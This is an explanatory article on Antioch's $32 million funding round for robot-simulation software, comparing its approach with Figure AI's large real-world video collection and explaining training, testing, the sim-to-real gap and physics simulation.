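# Antioch's $32 million funding round and how much real-world data robots need

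## What Antioch raised and what it claimed

On 8 September 2026 Antioch, a New York company that sells software for simulating robots, drones and other autonomous machines, announced that it had raised $32 million. The venture capital firm Greylock led the round, and A*, Category Ventures, BoxGroup and Icehouse Ventures took part. It was a Series A, usually the first large round a start-up raises once it has a product and some customers. Antioch works in physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Its customers build such machines and use its software to test changes on a simulated copy of the machine and its surroundings before trying them on the real one.

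Axios (2026) had already reported on 25 August that Antioch was seeking nearly $32 million, citing a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Greylock's Saam Motamedi joined the board, according to The Next Web's *Antioch raises $32m to test robots in simulation before they touch hardware*. Antioch did not disclose a valuation. Its last known valuation was a reported $60 million in April 2026, when investors put in $8.5 million. A* and Category Ventures led that seed round, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). A* had also led a smaller pre-seed round in December 2025, which Robotics & Automation News (2025) put at $4.25 million.

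Reports of the company's total funding differ because some leave out the December money. Antioch's own figure is $40.5 million, the sum of the April and September rounds. SiliconANGLE's *Antioch raises $32M to move robot testing into simulation* (2026) added the $4.25 million and arrived at $44.75 million. (The same outlet had earlier given the December round as $4.5 million, in SiliconANGLE's *Antioch prepares to accelerate simulated testing for autonomous robots after raising $8.5M* (2026).)

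Harry Mellsop, who had worked on Tesla's Autopilot driving software, started Antioch in May 2025 with four others. Two of them, Alex Langshur and Michael Calvey, had founded the security and intelligence company Transpose with him and sold it to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis in 2023. Colton Swingle came from Google DeepMind and Collin Schlager from Meta's Reality Labs. The Robot Report's *Antioch raises pre-seed funding to accelerate AI robotics testing* (2025) omits Calvey from the founders, and The Next Web omits Swingle. Individual backers include Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, and Adrian Macneil, who runs the robotics software company Foxglove.

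Mellsop's case to investors is based on the size of the industries that might use robots. In April, Mellsop said that manufacturing, logistics, construction, energy and agriculture make up $50 trillion of the world economy, compared with about $8 trillion for the office industries that language models are disrupting, and that AI's share of the physical industries was "basically zero today". The $50 trillion is the value of whole industries, and the amount they would spend on simulation software is much smaller and much less certain.

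### The headline and the product

The most widely quoted description of the round comes from a Forbes column by the technology columnist John Koetsier. In its title, Koetsier described the $32 million as a wager that robots can do without "A Billion Dollars Of Real-World Data". The billion dollars refers to Index, an initiative by the humanoid robot maker Figure AI to collect real-world recordings for training. Koetsier presented the two companies as rival answers to the question of where robots will get their experience. That is a good question, but the title doesn't describe Antioch well.

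Antioch sells a tool to companies that build robots but builds none itself, so it has no robot of its own that could do without the data. Its $32 million will pay for engineers and product development, while Figure's $1 billion is a budget for its own data effort. Antioch's customers still have to pay for their machines, their engineers and any data they collect.

The larger problem is that Antioch mainly sells testing. In its September announcement, reproduced in full in *Antioch*, the job site Simplify's profile of the company, Antioch describes its product as a "verifier", meaning software for working out whether a change will improve a machine before anyone touches the real one. A customer provides a description of its machine, including its sensors, software and operating limits. Antioch builds a simulation of the machine and adjusts it to match measurements from the real one. An engineer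 then changes something, such as the object-recognition program or a camera's position, and runs the new version through thousands of scenarios at once on rented computers. The engineer looks at what got better or worse and decides what to try next. Results from the real machine later go back into the simulator to keep it accurate.

Antioch named three daily uses in that announcement. The first two, continuous evaluation and faster development, consist of running tests and acting on the results. The third is synthetic data generation, the production of simulated examples for training, which Antioch recommended for rare failures, unusual environments and other cases that would be expensive or dangerous to record. The founders had also emphasized testing in the spring, when Langshur called scalable testing "the rate-limiting step" for automation and Mellsop complained of robotics teams "spending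 weeks staging warehouses" to validate their systems. The press release from Antioch (2026) made a promise about testing too, that customers could "move from simulation to real-world deployment with confidence".

The two customers that Antioch quoted, Amazon's camera business Ring and the manufacturing company Launchpad Build AI, both talked about testing and development speed. Neither described a robot that had learned its job from Antioch's data. The Next Web noted that as recently as April the company was concentrating on sensors and perception for autonomous vehicles, drones, and farm and construction machinery. Perception is easier to simulate than handling objects, which requires simulating physical contact.

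Mellsop does not hold the view in the title either. Koetsier reports that Mellsop thinks Figure's approach is out of reach for most companies, not that it is wrong. Mellsop called real-world data the gold standard and said that simulation helps a company become "sample efficient", a machine learning term for getting the same performance from fewer examples. Koetsier described the method as doing most of the training in simulation and using a smaller amount of good real data to improve the simulator. MaC Venture Capital recommended the column in a post under the same title, but wrote that real-world data "will always matter", even though it had a reason to repeat the stronger claim as an investor in Antioch's earlier rounds.

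Antioch's long-term plan also depends on having more real data. The company expects that simulators will eventually be world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings how a machine and its surroundings respond to each action. In its announcement on Simplify, it said that this approach would win but is held back today by a shortage of physical data. For now, Antioch programs the parts it understands, such as the shape of the machine, and uses real recordings to learn the rest. It would welcome a billion dollars' worth of real-world data, but it is betting that its customers can make progress before they have it.

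Antioch's claims about testing have grown more careful over the year. In April, SiliconANGLE described the company's mission as replacing the need for tests in the physical world, and in early May Robotics & Automation News described the platform as "designed to eliminate the need for physical testing", though both descriptions were in the outlets' own words. In September, Antioch called test sites, recorded datasets and hardware rigs necessary, though slow and expensive, and Ring's executive spoke of "reducing reliance" on physical tests.

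One claim is that simulation can replace tests on real machines. Koetsier's title suggests a second claim, that simulation can replace real-world data in training. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A company could train its robots entirely on real recordings and test them in simulation, or train them in simulation and trust only real tests.

### Policies, training and testing

A warehouse robot that lifts boxes off shelves might have an arm with a gripper, a pair of cameras, and sensors that measure the angle of each joint and the force on the gripper's fingers. Many times a second, an onboard program, called the robot's policy, uses the latest images and readings to choose the next commands, such as turning a joint two degrees or closing the fingers slightly. In much current research, the policy is a single neural network, a very large formula with millions or billions of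 adjustable numbers called parameters. Many working robots instead divide the job among a perception program that finds the box, a planner that chooses the arm's route, and a controller that moves the motors.

Training is the process of setting the parameters. In imitation learning, engineers start from recordings of a person doing the job properly. Each recording pairs what the robot sensed at each moment with the command the person gave. The training software feeds the sensor readings to the policy, compares the policy's command with the person's, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the difference, repeating this across all the recordings. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries things instead of copying recordings. A scoring rule gives it points when the box leaves the shelf intact, and the software adjusts the parameters towards whatever earned points. This takes a great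 many attempts, and most of the early ones fail, which is one reason researchers often do it in simulation, where a dropped box does no damage.

Testing comes after training and doesn't change the model's parameters. Engineers put the robot in front of shelves and count how often it succeeds and how it fails. A large part of Antioch's sales pitch rests on how slow this counting is, and a simple calculation supports the company's point. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 percent would still lift 300 boxes in a row without dropping one about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). An engineer therefore needs roughly 300 clean lifts to say, with 95 percent confidence, that the robot fails less than 1 percent of the time. At two minutes an attempt, including the time to put the box back, that takes ten hours. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean lifts and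 a hundred hours. These figures cover only one kind of box under one kind of light, and the count has to start again when someone changes the gripper software.

SiliconANGLE (2025) described the same burden from the side of the engineers, who have to reset the robot after every software tweak or move it elsewhere to test a different ability. A thousand simulated copies of the warehouse, running in parallel at real speed, could complete 3,000 lifts in the time a real robot needs for three. How useful those lifts are depends on how closely the simulated box behaves like a real one.

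Errors in a simulator have different consequences in training and in testing. Suppose the simulated cardboard is too stiff. If engineers use the simulator for training, the policy learns to squeeze too hard. They discover this when they first try the robot on a real shelf, and they lose some time but can correct the habit by adding real examples. If they use the same simulator as their final test, the robot passes, they ship it, and it crushes the customer's boxes. A simulator used for testing therefore has to be accurate about the things that make a robot fail, because the company won't catch its errors before shipping unless it keeps some physical tests.

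### The sim-to-real gap

Engineers call the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs in reality the sim-to-real gap. If the warehouse robot lifts 95 percent of simulated boxes and 70 percent of real ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. (These numbers are invented, but gaps in this direction are the usual worry.)

The gap comes from everything the simulator gets wrong or leaves out. Real cardboard sags when it is damp. Packing tape shines under the lamps and confuses the cameras. The gripper's rubber pads wear smooth after a month, and the motors respond a few thousandths of a second later than specified. None of these is hard to simulate alone once somebody has measured it, but simulating them all together is hard. Contact between objects is the hardest part, because a small error in friction can determine whether the box comes up or slides out of the gripper.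 Lifting a box can involve all three of the difficulties that Antioch, in its announcement, conceded for hand-built simulators: soft objects, manipulation that involves a lot of contact, and small interactions in uncontrolled places.

A simulator can be useful for testing even when its scores differ from real-world results. Suppose a new version of the software scores 97 percent in simulation and 76 percent in reality, while the old version scores 95 and 70. The simulator overestimates both versions but ranks them correctly, which may be enough for an engineer deciding which version to keep. A manager deciding whether the robot is ready for a customer's warehouse needs to know the 76 percent figure. Antioch defines a verifier as a tool that predicts whether a change will improve a system, which requires only a correct ranking. Antioch also talks about deploying with confidence, which requires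 the harder prediction of how well the robot will perform in reality.

Academic researchers also worry about the gap. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues observed that most reinforcement learning research takes place in simulation, which leaves it uncertain whether the findings carry over to physical machines. They built a real version of a four-legged robot long used as a test case in simulation, and it learned to walk from scratch in about an hour of physical experience. So some skills need no simulator and little real data. Walking is a favourable case, though, because the robot practises on every step and can usually carry on after a stumble, while a robot learning to lift boxes needs someone to put the box back.

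### Real-world data and why there is so little of it

Real-world data means recordings of real machines or people acting in real places. The most complete kind for training comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. If a worker guides the warehouse arm to the box with a hand controller, the log records the camera images, the joint angles, the gripper force and the worker's command at every instant, which is the data imitation learning requires. Recording an hour of this data takes one person and one robot an hour.

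Robots already at work produce logs too, which include the commands their own policies issued. A company with thousands of robots in the field gets these logs at little extra cost, but a company still building its first robot has none, which is why Koetsier wrote of firms that lack "a Tesla-sized fleet".

Egocentric video, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task, is much easier to gather. For example, a warehouse worker can wear a camera during a normal shift. The video shows hands, boxes and the order of events, but not how hard the fingers pressed, and it contains no motor commands. Engineers have to estimate the hand movements from the images and translate them for a gripper that may have two fingers instead of five.

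Engineers also need measurements and test results, even if they train robots entirely in simulation, such as the weight of the boxes, the friction of the gripper pads, the delay in the cameras and the outcome of each physical trial. They use some of these to calibrate the simulator, which means adjusting it until its output matches the real system, and they should keep others back to check its predictions. The real data that Mellsop says a company can do without is mostly training examples. Engineers still need the measurements, and they need more of them for every new machine and site that the simulator has to cover.

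Language model developers had an easier start because they could collect text that people had been posting online for decades. Nobody was posting the joint angles and gripper forces of warehouse robots. There were few such robots, their owners had no reason to publish the logs, and a log from one arm is of limited use for another with different joints and a different gripper. Developers also have to customise autonomy software for each kind of robot, SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025. Online video is plentiful, but it has the same gaps as egocentric video and often a worse camera angle.

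The physical data that does exist also shows mostly normal operation and few failures, as Antioch pointed out in its announcement. A warehouse robot that drops one box in a thousand yields 999 recordings of ordinary lifts for each recording of the event its engineers most want to study. Data from the latest version of a machine is even scarcer, because the machine is new. Simulation can produce any number of failures, but only as accurately as someone has modelled them. The other way to get more data is to record on a much larger scale, which Figure has set out to do.

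## Collecting real-world data at scale: Figure's Index

Figure AI pays people around the world to film themselves doing chores, and uses the videos to train Helix, the neural network that controls its humanoid robots. Figure calls both the video collection and the phone app behind it Index. It published its launch announcement, *Introducing Index*, in late August 2026, about two weeks before Antioch's announcement. In it, Figure argued that the data for a general-purpose robot "doesn't exist on the internet" and has to come from the real world.

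Index grew out of a project that Figure announced in September 2025 with Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000 homes. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes collecting egocentric video of people going about their day in Brookfield homes, then training Helix on it. Afterwards, the robot could walk through a cluttered home on a command such as "go to the fridge", although Figure had used no robot recordings to teach it this. To navigate, Helix only had to choose how fast to move in each direction and how fast to turn. Video suits this well because the camera's path through the room shows how the person moved.

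### From chores to training data

Anyone can download the app, record a task at home or at work, and upload the video. People have filmed themselves cooking, folding laundry, changing a car's oil and cleaning out cat litter. Customers can also book a contributor to do their chores on camera. Figure first tried to buy such videos, but found that vendors could not supply enough of them, or enough variety, at the quality it wanted.

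Uploads go through five stages. Automatic filters first remove videos with technical or visual faults or unsuitable content. Human analysts then audit samples from individual users to catch people who deliberately try to fool the filters, a predictable problem when strangers are paid to upload. In the third stage, software converts each segment of video into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. It discards any segment too close to one that Figure has already accepted, because yet another video of the same person washing the same plates teaches a robot very little.

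Figure then rebalances the remaining videos so that the most popular chores don't crowd out the rest. It sets a quota for each task and groups the videos by their embeddings to preserve variety that the task names don't capture. Finally, it adds text captions at several levels of detail. For example, a whole video might be captioned "making a bed", and a few seconds of it "pulling up the left corner".

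Figure's launch statistics on uploads count video before any of this sorting, so they overstate how much training data it has. Like other egocentric video, even the uploads that pass every stage contain no motor commands. Uploaded video is therefore less useful per hour than robot recordings for teaching a particular skill, though it is far cheaper and comes from many more places. Per 1,000 hours, Figure counts 373 tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 environments, an average of less than nine hours per environment.

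### The size and price of the collection

By the August launch, people in 108 countries had downloaded the app 264,000 times and uploaded over 16 million videos. The app had more than 44,000 weekly users and was receiving 30 minutes of video every second. That rate equals 43,200 hours of video a day, or 4.9 years of continuous footage.

The collection has grown quickly since then. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reported 35 minutes of video a second and over 115,000 weekly users in September. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reported more than 90,000 weekly contributors, a lower figure perhaps because some users upload nothing. According to 东方财富网's *Figure大会透露未来路线* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Figure's founder and chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in a staff meeting the company published on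 22 October that Index had collected 37.5 million videos and was adding about 81 minutes a second. That is roughly 116,600 hours a day.

Figure had paid contributors $15 million by the August launch, or about 94 cents for each of the 16 million videos. Later totals allow a rough estimate of the pay per hour of footage. In the roughly eight weeks between the launch and October, the collection grew by 21.5 million videos, and daily uploads rose from 43,200 hours to 116,600. If the daily rate stayed within that range, the average video lasted between 7 and 18 minutes. At 94 cents a video, contributors would have earned about $3 to $8 per hour of footage, assuming the earlier videos were about as long.

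The billion dollars in Koetsier's headline about Antioch covers both data and compute. In August, Figure committed to spending over $1 billion on the two over the following twelve months, but did not announce the split. Adcock said in October that data was costing $8.1 million a week, or about $420 million a year at that rate. He expected the spending to grow, and thought that over the next twelve months it might exceed what most robotics companies have raised in their entire history. Given these numbers, Mellsop's remark that few companies could copy Figure seems right. Figure has also agreed to buy $3.5 billion of computing capacity from the cloud company Nscale, but that capacity only starts to arrive in the second half of 2027, so it falls largely outside the twelve months.

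### The trial in 30 rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published a test of whether this video helps a robot do housework. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 robots to do three chores, according to a series of posts by Adcock (2026) with four hours of footage. The robots had never been in the homes, and Figure had collected no training data there.

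Figure compared two sets of policies. It trained one set, starting from random parameters, on recordings of the three chores being done in other places. For the other set, it first trained a network on Index alone, a step called pretraining, and then on the same recordings. The network design, training method and test conditions were the same for both. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of Figure's write-up, lists the results of 140 attempts at each chore for each set.

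| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
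| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Most reports describe a rise in the success rate from 9 to 56 percent because Figure's text lists the first total as 9 percent, but its chart shows 35 successes in 420 attempts, or 8.3 percent. Either way, the rise is far too large to be due to chance.

The scoring was strict. A robot that folded all four towels but left one out of the basket failed, and so did any robot that a person had to stop for safety. Robots had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. Staff scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding without a fixed layout, and an AI model and then a person checked that none of the test objects appeared in the chore data. The tests were also blind, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

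Figure called the result zero-shot, which usually means performing a task, or working in a place, without any training examples from it. Here the term applies to the homes and the objects. The robots had been trained on all three chores, with a separate version of the network for each, and the Index videos also contained the chores. Figure said that no single chore made up more than 1.90 percent of the pretraining data, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, but at the August rate, 1.9 percent of one day's uploads is still about 820 hours of video.

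The 8 percent came from policies that Figure trained from scratch for the comparison, so the trial shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining. Koetsier described the result as a "6X jump in performance" that Figure's robots had made in a month, but its earlier robots had not been working at the 8 percent level. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on images and text. Testing a third set of policies, pretrained on ordinary images and text, would show how much of the gain depends on videos of people doing chores.

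Figure made one comparison between Helix 2.5, its new model, and Helix 02. The Helix 02 policy had been trained on one of these behaviours with data recorded in the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data, in homes it had not been trained in. This is the most relevant result for a company hoping to sell household robots, which could not afford to record new training data in every customer's home.

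### Is 56 percent good?

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, collected criticisms of Figure's results from two competitors. Tony Zhao, who runs the home robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization (the ability to cope with new places and objects), and that the robots had failed 183 times. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion control company Synapticon, argued that the results prove imitation learning does not generalize at all, because a system that generalizes works in a new place every time.

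Zhao's criticism is fair, although scoring whole chores makes the robots look clumsier than they are with single objects. If each toy is an independent chance to fail, a robot that clears 14 toys 40 percent of the time succeeds with each one about 94 percent of the time (0.94^14 ≈ 0.42). The same calculation gives about 89 percent for each towel. Sunday has reported that its own robot folded a single garment in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1 percent. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 96 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for Figure's robot. This is only a rough comparison because the robots and the laundry differed, but Figure's robot is still far from reliable enough to do housework unsupervised.

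Ensslen makes a weaker argument by treating unreliability as a failure to generalize. A robot that succeeded at folding towels 56 percent of the time both in its own laboratory and in strangers' homes would be generalizing well, even though it was bad at folding towels. Measuring generalization requires comparing performance in familiar and unfamiliar places. The closest comparison Figure has published is with Helix 02, where the new homes did not seem to lower performance much. The 极客公园 writer complained, more practically, that the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit show homes.

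### Figure's scaling law

Figure also reported that more video improves the model at a predictable rate. Language model developers have spent billions of dollars on training because similar relationships, known as scaling laws, let them estimate the improvement before paying for it.

To look for one, Figure trained four models of the same size on 1, 2, 4 and 8 times as much Index data, with each smaller set contained in the next. It trained all four further on the same chore data, then tested them on robot recordings kept out of training. At every moment in a recording, the model predicted the robot's next action. The prediction error, called the loss, fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Figure used the results from the three models trained on less data to predict the loss of the fourth before training it, and was off by 0.54 percent of the total change in loss between the smallest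 and largest datasets.

The curve may be a power law, as an analysts' note quoted in 中财网's *Figure Helix 2.5突破零样本泛化 人形机器人量产拐点临近* (2026) described it. A common form is

L(D) = c + a·D^(−b)

where L is the loss, D is the amount of data, and a, b and c are constants that researchers choose to fit the results. The constant c is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If Figure used this form, three models would be just enough to fix the three constants, and any three points on a smoothly flattening curve would fit. The only real test would then be the prediction for the fourth model, which was very accurate but reached just one doubling ahead. Figure wrote in August that it was "on a path to 100x", and a hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings. A model of fixed size would probably stop benefiting somewhere along the way, so Figure would have to make the models larger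 too, and this experiment did not vary their size.

The bigger limitation is that Figure measured prediction error, not finished chores. The test recordings show where a robot was at each moment and what it did next. A robot working on its own makes small mistakes, which soon put it in positions that may not appear in any recording. A slightly lower prediction error might prevent many of those mistakes or hardly any. Figure has reported only two results for success in real homes, one with Index and one without, which are too few to draw a curve. It could measure how success changes as prediction error falls by testing all four models in the 30 homes.

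Adcock told staff in October that Figure had tested a model trained on its largest dataset so far. He called the early impression "Baby AGI" but gave no results. By early December he was promising robots that could work for hours in unfamiliar homes, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the shortage of robot data as a 100,000-year data gap in the journal *Science Robotics* in August 2025. The figure is an estimate of how long one person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time. The datasets of robot recordings were tiny by comparison.

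Figure's uploads look impressive by comparison. At the August rate of 4.9 years of video a day, Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about 55 years. At the October rate, it would take about 21 years. If Figure did reach 100 times its August rate, it would take less than seven months.

These calculations compare hours of watching with hours of reading, though, and nobody knows how many hours of video a robot needs to learn as much about handling objects as a language model learns about language from a thousand pages. Goldberg's number describes how much text language models had, and Goldberg expects robots to need more than that. Goldberg also doubts that video can fill the gap, because recovering a person's exact movements in three dimensions from flat images is hard. Teleoperation captures those movements, but far too slowly to close the gap. Sergey Levine, another Berkeley roboticist,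 also argues that human video is a poor substitute for data from real robots.

Goldberg proposes using what he calls good old-fashioned engineering to get robots into paid work sooner. Engineers would write conventional programs for the parts of the job they understand, such as planning a route for the arm, and use learned policies for the rest. Once the robots were reliable enough for customers to buy, they would record data all day while they worked, and the company could use that data to improve them and sell more. His examples are Waymo's driverless taxis and the parcel-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded.

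This plan needs a robot that customers will pay for before it has much data of its own. It doesn't need a billion dollars of video or a simulator that can replace real data. A company trying to build such a robot could use a testing tool like Antioch's to find faults sooner.

### Brooks's objection about touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot and a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, made a more basic objection in a September 2025 essay. He argued that today's humanoid robots will not learn dexterity from videos of people, because people rely on touch when they use their hands and videos don't record it. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, even though they could see it.

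Brooks's second argument is that speech and image recognition worked so well partly because engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and prepare sound and images. He argues that they have no comparable tradition for touch, so collecting more data of a different kind will not help.

Index made a large difference in the 30 homes, including with towels and duvets, which change shape when a robot pulls on them. Koetsier wrote in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet* that contributors often use body cameras and sensors, but the pipeline Figure described processes video, with no mention of force or touch. So a robot can learn something useful about handling objects from video of people, contrary to Brooks's claim that video is useless for this.

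But the chores in the trial leave a lot of room for error. A robot can squeeze a towel much too hard without damaging it. If it misses a toy, it can usually see the mistake and try again, as one did in Figure's footage. The robots also stepped back and repositioned themselves after a failed grasp, sometimes walking round to the other side of the bed. Vision is enough for these corrections, but a person lighting a match has to adjust their grip by feel within a fraction of a second.

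Figure's own engineering also supports part of Brooks's argument. *Scaling Helix*, an earlier account of Figure's parcel-handling robots, describes feeding force measurements into the policy to give it "a basic sense of touch". The later *Introducing Helix 02* describes a policy that also uses palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors. Fox reported that the sensors on Figure 03 can detect a force as small as three grams. Recordings from the robot itself can therefore add touch to the training data, even though the Index videos lack it.

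The home trial cannot separate the effect of the pretraining from that of the fingertip sensors, because Figure changed only the pretraining. Running the same policies with the sensors switched off would show how much the sensors matter for handling towels and toys. A chore such as buttoning a shirt would be a harder test of Brooks's claim.

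## Building a simulator and calibrating it to a real machine

A company that cannot afford a collection like Index can use a simulator to generate some of the experience its robots lack. At each step, the simulator calculates the forces on the robot and its surroundings, then works out where everything will be a few thousandths of a second later. Antioch's simulator runs at 240 physics steps a second, according to *Accelerating physical AI development*, a customer story by Nebius, the cloud company that rents Antioch its computers.

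### One simulated time step

Suppose the warehouse robot has its gripper around a box, and its policy has just sent a command to raise the arm. *Computation*, a chapter in the manual for MuJoCo, a physics engine that many robotics researchers use, lists 26 stages in a single simulation step. The engine first calculates where every part of the arm is from the joint angles, and checks which shapes are touching. A model of the motors turns the policy's command into forces on the joints. The engine calculates how the arm and the box would accelerate without contact between them, then works out the contact forces and corrects the accelerations.

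The equation behind these stages is a version of Newton's second law for a machine with many joints:

M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

Here a is the list of accelerations, M describes how mass is distributed around the joints, and c covers gravity and the effects of rotation. τ is the force from the motors and anything else acting on the joints, such as springs. f is the contact forces, and Jᵀ converts a force at the fingertips into the forces it causes at each joint.

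Once the engine has the accelerations, most simulators update the speeds and positions with two short sums, which Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, give as

new speed = old speed + acceleration × Δt

new position = old position + new speed × Δt

where Δt is the length of the step. Sensor models then turn the simulated state into the joint readings and camera images that the real robot would have produced. The policy uses them to choose its next command, just as it would on the real robot.

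The policy usually runs more slowly than the physics. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a platform for comparing simulated robots with real ones, sent commands about 100 times a second and advanced the physics in one-millisecond steps, so the engine took about ten steps for every command.

Most of a physics simulation is easy for a computer. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, and engineers have had fast methods for calculating the motion of jointed arms for decades. Given the masses and forces, the simulator can calculate the accelerations directly. But nobody can supply the contact forces in advance, because they depend on the motion the simulator has to calculate.

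### Contact, cloth and soft objects

Real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic bumps catching on one another. No robot simulator could track all of this, so physics engines use rules that reproduce the overall effect, as Beker and colleagues explain. Under these rules, touching surfaces can push each other apart but cannot pull. Friction resists sideways motion with a force of at most μ times the pushing force, where μ, the coefficient of friction, describes how well the surfaces grip each other. If a force within that limit is enough to prevent sliding, the surfaces stick. Otherwise they slide, and friction opposes the motion at its maximum strength.

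These rules are simple to apply to one contact. But a box in a gripper may touch two rubber pads, the shelf and another box beside it, each at several points, and whether it slips at one point depends on the forces at all the others. So the engine has to solve for all the contacts together, without knowing beforehand which will stick, slide or separate. With the strictest version of the rules, this can take impractically long in the worst case, so many engines use a simplified version.

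Some simplifications have visible side effects. A sliding object may rise slightly off the surface, or an object that friction should hold still may creep, such as a box slowly slipping out of a simulated gripper's firm grasp. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), which compared the methods in common simulators, found that some of these approximations could severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. MuJoCo's developers, whose engine simplifies the strict contact rules, reply that those rules are also an approximation because they assume perfectly hard objects. Real robots often have soft pads where they touch things, and an object resting on a soft surface does rise a little as it starts to slide. This argument applies better to a rubber gripper pad than to a steel part sliding into a steel slot.

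Even the strict rules do not always give a single answer. A rigid box standing on its four corners could distribute its weight among them in infinitely many ways without moving. The solver returns one of these distributions. The choice does not change the box's motion, but it could affect a policy that uses the force on each corner as input.

An object's simulated shape can also be wrong. MuJoCo displays a detailed mesh on screen but, for speed, calculates collisions by default using the mesh's convex hull, the shape a tight rubber skin would make around it. A simulated mug would look normal, but its opening would be sealed and a finger could not pass through its handle. Engineers avoid this by building the mug out of several simpler pieces.

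Contact also magnifies small errors. The MuJoCo manual warns that even a tiny difference between two starting states becomes significant as the simulation runs, especially when objects touch. Real objects behave the same way. A simulator therefore cannot be expected to predict exactly where one tumbling box will land, although it may still predict how often boxes fall.

Cloth is harder still because it has no fixed shape. A simulator has to represent a towel as a mesh of many points, each moving separately and possibly touching any other part of the towel. Yin and colleagues model cloth as a thin shell of triangles, and sponges and other soft solids as blocks of tiny pyramids. Their model of paper also has to store its creases. To keep the calculation manageable, their software lets the robot move the cloth but does not apply the cloth's forces to the robot, so a heavy wet towel would not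 slow the simulated arm.

Wing VC's *The Simulation Stack in Robotics*, an investor's guide to the field, adds liquids, suction grippers, transparent objects and touch sensors to the list of things physics engines handle badly. Most manipulation involves at least one of them. According to the guide, this is a big part of why simulation worked for walking well before it worked for handling objects. Two of the three chores in Figure's home trial, folding towels and making beds, would be hard to simulate for the same reason.

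### Simulating cameras and radar

A policy receives sensor readings, not the true positions calculated by the physics engine, so the simulator has to reproduce the sensors' faults too. For a camera, the software renders an image of the scene from the lens's position, with suitable lighting, blur and noise. For lidar and radar, which measure distance with laser pulses and radio waves respectively, it traces rays from the sensor into the scene and calculates what each surface reflects back.

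NVIDIA tested a simulated radar against a real one in older work on DRIVE Sim, its simulator for self-driving cars. Engineers put metal reflectors in an open area at a test centre in California, in front of a car with a 77-gigahertz radar. They measured the reflectors' positions with a lidar on the roof, built the same scene in the simulator and compared the readings. They recorded 1,211 positions, 579 with a strong reflector and 632 with one about a twelfth as reflective. The errors in distance, angle and signal strength had similar averages and spreads in the real and simulated data, but the radar's detection area differed between the two beyond 80 metres.

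The engineers then placed two reflectors close together, because a radar may merge two nearby objects into one. They counted how often the real and simulated radars reported the expected number of objects, and counted a comparison as successful if the two percentages were less than 20 points apart. Of the 15 comparisons, 11 succeeded, one fell exactly on the limit, and three were far off. When the reflectors were 50 metres ahead and half a metre apart, the real radar's long-range scan merged them every time, but the simulated one merged them in only 5 percent of scans. In another position, with the reflectors a metre apart, the real radar separated them in 5 percent of scans and the simulated radar in all of them. The third mismatch came from two reflectors in the same place, which the simulated radar reported as two objects in 40 percent of scans.

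NVIDIA concluded that the simulated radar was close enough overall. But in all three large mismatches, the simulated radar reported more separate objects than the real one. If a pedestrian stood beside a parked car, the simulator could give the driving software two clear objects when the real radar would have given it one. NVIDIA attributed the errors mainly to missing information. The radar's data sheet described its ability to separate objects at only a few angles, and NVIDIA had to estimate how the radar picked real echoes out of the noise because the manufacturer kept that method secret. A robot company that buys its sensors may have the same problem.

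The targets were also about as simple as radar targets can be. Cars, motorcycles and people have complicated shapes and mix many materials, and NVIDIA left them for later experiments.

### Building a scene from video

Someone also has to build the simulated warehouse. Until recently, an artist or engineer had to model each shelf and box by hand, but several research groups can now generate much of a scene from video. *HoloScene* (2025) describes a method that takes a single video, uses a generative model to complete the parts of objects that the camera did not capture, and runs a physics simulation to check that the objects are stable where it has placed them. *WorldMirror* (2026) starts from a video of a robot at work and a log of the robot's movements, and an AI agent repeatedly revises the scene. The finished copy should look right, contain objects that can move separately, and line up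 with the robot well enough for the recorded movements to run unchanged.

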